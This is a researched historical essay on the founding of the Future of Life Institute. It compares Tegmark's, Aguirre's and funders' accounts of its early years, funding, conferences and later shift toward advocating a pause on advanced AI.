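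Open Philanthropy found fewer very strong proposals than FLI's figures had led it to expect. Some good applicants withdrew, possibly because the budgets were too small to justify the work of applying. This may help explain why the winning projects included rather little on deep learning, the technique behind today's leading AI models. Open Philanthropy also thought it "somewhat risky" to run such an institute entirely with volunteers, though this kept costs low.

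FLI probably hired its first staff in the second half of 2015. Open Philanthropy still described it as all-volunteer around the middle of that year, but by 17 November, when Krakovna advertised for a project coordinator and a news editor, she described it as "mostly" volunteer-run. In early 2016 it had two people working on communications, one of them a recent hire who wrote and selected news for the website.

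In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave FLI $100,000 for general support, mainly because of the Puerto Rico conference. The conference had attracted prominent people with no previous interest in AI safety, and many of them seemed to take the subject more seriously afterwards. Open Philanthropy also praised FLI's network, its values and its ability to get things done.

Open Philanthropy had doubts about everything else FLI planned to do. It wasn't sure that other causes lacked the attention or credibility that FLI had brought to AI risk. It did not expect the articles FLI had published so far to do much for press coverage. It was least convinced by a campaign, with a budget of about $100,000, to persuade universities, cities and individuals not to invest in companies that make nuclear weapons. It saw only a weak link between divestment and nuclear policy, even if many of those asked agreed to divest.

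In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016* (2016), project coordinator Lucas Perry reported that the campaign had helped the City of Cambridge, Massachusetts, divest its $1 billion portfolio from makers of nuclear weapons. That was a good result for a small team, but it doesn't answer Open Philanthropy's objection that divestment would do little to change what governments do with their weapons.

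## How the founders and later writers have told the story

Tegmark (2017) told the story at length in *Life 3.0*, a popular book about where AI might lead, published three years after the launch. It opens with "The Tale of the Omega Team", a fictional story in which a secretive group inside a company builds a powerful AI and hides it from the world. The epilogue, "The Tale of the FLI Team", is set on the flight home from an FLI conference in January 2017. Tegmark wanted to leave readers hopeful and tells the story as an adventure that turned out well, so it helps to compare his account with what other people remembered.

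### The Tale of the FLI Team

By this account, FLI began with Tegmark's New Year's resolution for 2014, which was to stop complaining about anything without thinking seriously about what he could do about it. His oldest complaint, from when he learned about the nuclear arms race at fourteen, was that technology's power was growing faster than the wisdom to manage it. During the January tour for *Our Mathematical Universe*, he and Chita-Tegmark planned a nonprofit. She insisted on a positive name, as far as possible from "Doom & Gloom Institute". Oxford already had a Future of Humanity Institute, so they settled on Future of Life. She probably had a good deal of influence on the optimistic half of FLI's mission.

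On 22 January the tour reached Santa Cruz, where the couple persuaded Aguirre over dinner. The following week Tegmark was in London. He visited DeepMind, which Google had just bought, and came away with a gut feeling that its plan to "solve intelligence" might really work. The next evening he described FLI to Tallinn over Skype, and an hour later Tallinn had agreed to give up to $100,000 a year. (After the Puerto Rico conference, Tallinn joked that it was the best investment he had ever made.)

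In Tegmark's book, FLI already had a name, a promise of money and four of its five founders when he visited the Science Museum. He saw Stephenson's Rocket, Babbage's calculating machine and an exhibit on the history of brain science. On the way to the Underground he wept in a tunnel full of pedestrians, because it had struck him that in finding out what they are, people might also be making themselves obsolete. He writes only that the experience strengthened his resolve. Andrew Anthony opened his Observer profile of Tegmark with the weeping, and anyone who reads the scene on its own could easily mistake it for the moment FLI began.

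Five days later the couple invited Krakovna to dinner, "and before we'd finished the sushi, FLI had been born". Counting forward from the tour dates puts that dinner in early February, before the March and May dates that other sources give for the founding. The book also has a photograph of the five founders celebrating FLI's incorporation on 23 May, the day before the launch. This strengthens the case for May, which otherwise rests on the MIT event. March is the hardest of the three dates to explain.

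Tegmark's epilogue does not mention the CFAR workshop, the visit to MIRI or Matt Wage, who supplied part of the seed money. It credits Krakovna with founding the Citadel house, whereas CFAR says several people rented it together. The larger difference is over whose idea FLI was. CFAR says four of the founders had been looking for a project since 2013, while Tegmark says one couple thought of an institute and recruited the others one at a time. Both accounts can be true, since people who have spent a year looking for a project are easy to recruit. That would explain why recruiting Aguirre took one dinner and recruiting Tallinn took one hour.

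Tegmark also calls the April 2014 op-ed FLI's first project. He says he phoned or Skyped large numbers of AI researchers to get enough of them to Puerto Rico. Having well-known people on the organising committee no doubt helped, but Tegmark had to persuade some researchers himself.

Tegmark concludes that if "a ragtag bunch of unpaid volunteers" could make a difference, so can anyone. The volunteers did plenty of dull work. More than eight thousand people signed the 2015 open letter online, and volunteers in Boston and India checked the names in shifts, removing entries such as "HAL 9000" and "Skynet". But details in Tegmark's own account weaken his conclusion, because they show that FLI had advantages most volunteer groups lack. A friend promised $100,000 a year after one call. FLI also opened its grant competition about a week after Musk's gift was publicly announced, which Tegmark says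 was possible only because he and Aguirre had spent a decade running similar competitions in physics.

### A resolution misdated by a year

The resolution came up again on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution…* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022), the web page for the episode, opens with the resolution and dates it to 1 January 2015. The date came from Tegmark, who said in the interview that the resolution had led him to start FLI and then hold the Puerto Rico conference.

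The resolution can't date from New Year's Day 2015, because FLI was by then most of a year old. Tegmark was already in Puerto Rico, where he and Chita-Tegmark had danced on a beach to celebrate the new year. The conference opened there the next day, and bringing 79 people to the island must have taken earlier planning. The book's date, a year earlier, fits everything else, because the book ties the resolution to Tegmark's book tour and Google's purchase of DeepMind, both in January 2014. The page for the episode also gives 2014 as the year Tegmark founded FLI, two paragraphs after the wrong date.

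This looks like an ordinary slip of memory, but the story had changed in another way too. In the book, Tegmark complained about technology in general, whereas in 2022 his complaint was that people weren't taking AI safety seriously. An interview that Davey (2017) published in *Transcript* helps to decide between the two versions. Tegmark recalled there that at the first brainstorming meeting, in his house, people generally felt that AI deserved the most attention because it could transform the world sooner and more dramatically than, for example, climate change. If the meeting had to settle that, the founders had not set out to start an AI organisation, even if AI was already much on Tegmark's mind. The broad mission statement and the mixed programme at MIT also suggest this. The 2022 version leaves this out and makes FLI sound as if it had been about AI safety from the start.

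### From convening to campaigning

Aguirre's recollections, in the February 2025 interview with Daniel Filan of AXRP, are much calmer than Tegmark's. Aguirre's "pleasantly abstract" subject is hard to reconcile with Tegmark crying in a tunnel, though the two founders may have felt differently about it. Their factual accounts are closer. Aguirre remembered AGI seeming decades away, and Tegmark reported in 2017 that the typical guess in a poll at FLI's latest conference was still "some decades from now".

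Aguirre also describes starting Metaculus, a forecasting website, which the epilogue omits. He started it at the same time as FLI and partly to serve it, reasoning that anyone who hopes to steer the future needs some idea of what is likely to happen. It helped FLI "surprisingly little". Aguirre found that whether an event is 70% or 80% likely hardly ever affects a decision, but that turning a vague worry into a precise question is often valuable.

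He describes the early FLI as "a more academic group" and a convener that got academics, companies and nonprofits talking to each other before they were used to it. "Convener" is fair, but "academic" describes most of the founders and their guests better than it describes the work, since FLI's first two public efforts were a newspaper-style opinion piece and a panel hosted by an actor.

FLI's January 2017 conference at Asilomar, in California, is an example of how FLI brought people together. FLI's Lucas Perry read through the many reports and position papers on AI and extracted their opinions. The FLI team condensed these into a list of principles, which the participants revised before and during the meeting. FLI then surveyed the participants and kept the 23 principles that at least 90% supported. One of them is that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety.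 The participants included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Google's co-founder Larry Page, Musk, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic.

A rule requiring 90% agreement leaves only statements that almost everyone can sign. Tegmark admits that it eliminated some of his own favourites. Two years earlier, the most alarming word in the Puerto Rico letter was "pitfalls".

In those days, Aguirre told Filan, FLI could get the heads of the AI laboratories into one room, "smiling and agreeing with each other". Now some of them are bitter rivals. FLI had taken political positions before 2023, against autonomous weapons and nuclear arms, but Aguirre points out that these threatened the big AI companies' interests less. All three founders of DeepMind signed FLI's 2018 letter on autonomous weapons, which supports his point. By March 2023 the companies were competing to build more powerful systems, and in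 its pause letter that month FLI asked them to halt work on anything more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months.

Aguirre says FLI has been more of an advocate since then because of the level of risk. By 2025 it wanted compulsory licences for the most powerful systems, with independent checks before release, and still wanted a pause on AGI. It also opposed building superintelligence until developers could give something like a proof of safety. Aguirre compared people trying to control a superintelligence to ten kindergartners who bring in a chief executive to solve their problems. The children would not be in charge, and he thinks nobody yet knows whether people would do any better.

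The change seems to have begun before the letter. In his mid-2022 interview with Wiblin and Harris, Tegmark was already comparing technology companies to tobacco companies and objecting to how much AI research they paid for. He called the rise of huge models that nobody understands "the worst-case scenario". He also found it hard to picture humanity deciding "to stop for a little bit" to make them safe. FLI's letter asked for such a pause less than nine months later.

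In the epilogue, Tegmark ended his list of signs that AI safety had gone mainstream with OpenAI, which Musk had helped to launch as a nonprofit "pursuing beneficial AI". That example has aged badly, since six years later FLI called for a pause on training AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4.

An institute that tells companies to stop will find it harder to invite their leaders to conferences. But if the leaders had already become enemies, as Aguirre believes some of them had, FLI gave up less by changing course than it would have in 2017.

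### One founder at a time

Journalists now tend to tell FLI's story through Tegmark. The Wall Street Journal (2026) profiled him in January, and in August TIME's *Max Tegmark* (2026) put him on its list of the 100 most influential people in AI and called him "the founder" of FLI. Filan, however, introduced the AXRP interview by saying that behind FLI and Metaculus "lie one man: Anthony Aguirre". Aguirre corrected this within two minutes by mentioning Tegmark "and a few others".

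Krakovna loses the most credit when an account names only one founder, because she organised the people who did the work. The Future of Life Institute does acknowledge on its website that she coordinated the volunteers who ran it at first.

TIME wrote mainly about FLI's current work, including grading the biggest AI companies on safety. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, in the summer of 2026. In 2015 FLI relied on people from such companies to help organise its conference.

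FLI's critics have mostly focused on these later campaigns, but some of their objections also apply to its beginnings. The pause letter cited a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote it, replied that the letter promoted "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI" while ignoring harms that were already happening. In FLI's defence, the letter did warn about propaganda and lost jobs, and Gary Marcus, a prominent signatory, said he had signed out of concern about near-term risks of that kind. The charge doesn't fit FLI's first public evening, where two of the five talks were about genetic testing and the middle class. It fits FLI's early funding better, because Tallinn and Musk, who paid for much of the early work, were both worried about superintelligence before they gave FLI anything.

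### Later money, later jobs and "the oldest"

Musk had no part in founding FLI, though his close association with it makes it easy to assume he paid for it. In January 2023 the Swedish magazine Expo reported that FLI had offered $100,000 to a foundation set up by a far-right online newspaper. Tegmark answered that FLI had learned of the paper's views in its later checks and had withdrawn the offer at once. The headlines in Expo and then in Vice called FLI "Elon Musk-funded" and "Elon Musk-backed". Musk had funded FLI's first research grants, but by 2023 the label was out of date. In 2021 FLI had received about $665 million in cryptocurrency from the programmer Vitalik Buterin, more than sixty times Musk's gift.

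According to Tegmark, Musk came to FLI's attention on 2 August 2014, when he tweeted that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. They spoke by phone a few weeks later, and Musk agreed to join the advisory board. In another call, on 27 December, Musk nearly declined to fund the research programme. He feared it would create a false sense of security and let reckless developers profess concern for safety while they carried on as before. Tegmark argued it would bring far more researchers into AI safety. After the line dropped, Musk emailed an offer of $5 million over three years and in the next sentence suggested making it $10 million.

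This sequence also undercuts Musk's explanation that he made the gift because of the open letter. He had offered the money about a week before anyone signed the letter, and had told the conference about it on 4 January, without giving the amount. He may have seen a draft. The signatures certainly made the gift easier to justify in public, but they cannot have persuaded him to make it.

Later accounts also describe the founders by jobs they took up afterward. The March 2014 entry in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute* calls Krakovna an "AI safety researcher" and Tegmark a physicist "and AI researcher". At the time she was a graduate student and he was a cosmologist. Tegmark turned his MIT group to machine learning in about 2016, partly because of FLI. He told FLI's podcast that he was already spending so much of his free time on AI that he might as well align his research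 with it. Lists like this one therefore get the order backwards, since both of them became AI researchers partly through FLI. Tallinn has a grander title in later accounts, which usually call him a co-founder of Skype. The Future of Life Institute (2014) introduced him at the launch as a "founding engineer of Skype".

The last of these errors is FLI's own claim, at the foot of its web pages, to be "the world's oldest and largest AI think tank". The line now appears under the post about the MIT launch, when FLI was the newest of four sister organisations. MIRI was founded in 2000 under another name and still exists. For most of its history MIRI did technical research rather than policy work, which could be a reason not to count it as a think tank, but FLI also did very little policy work in its first years. Filan correctly calls FLI "one of the oldest" organisations in the field.
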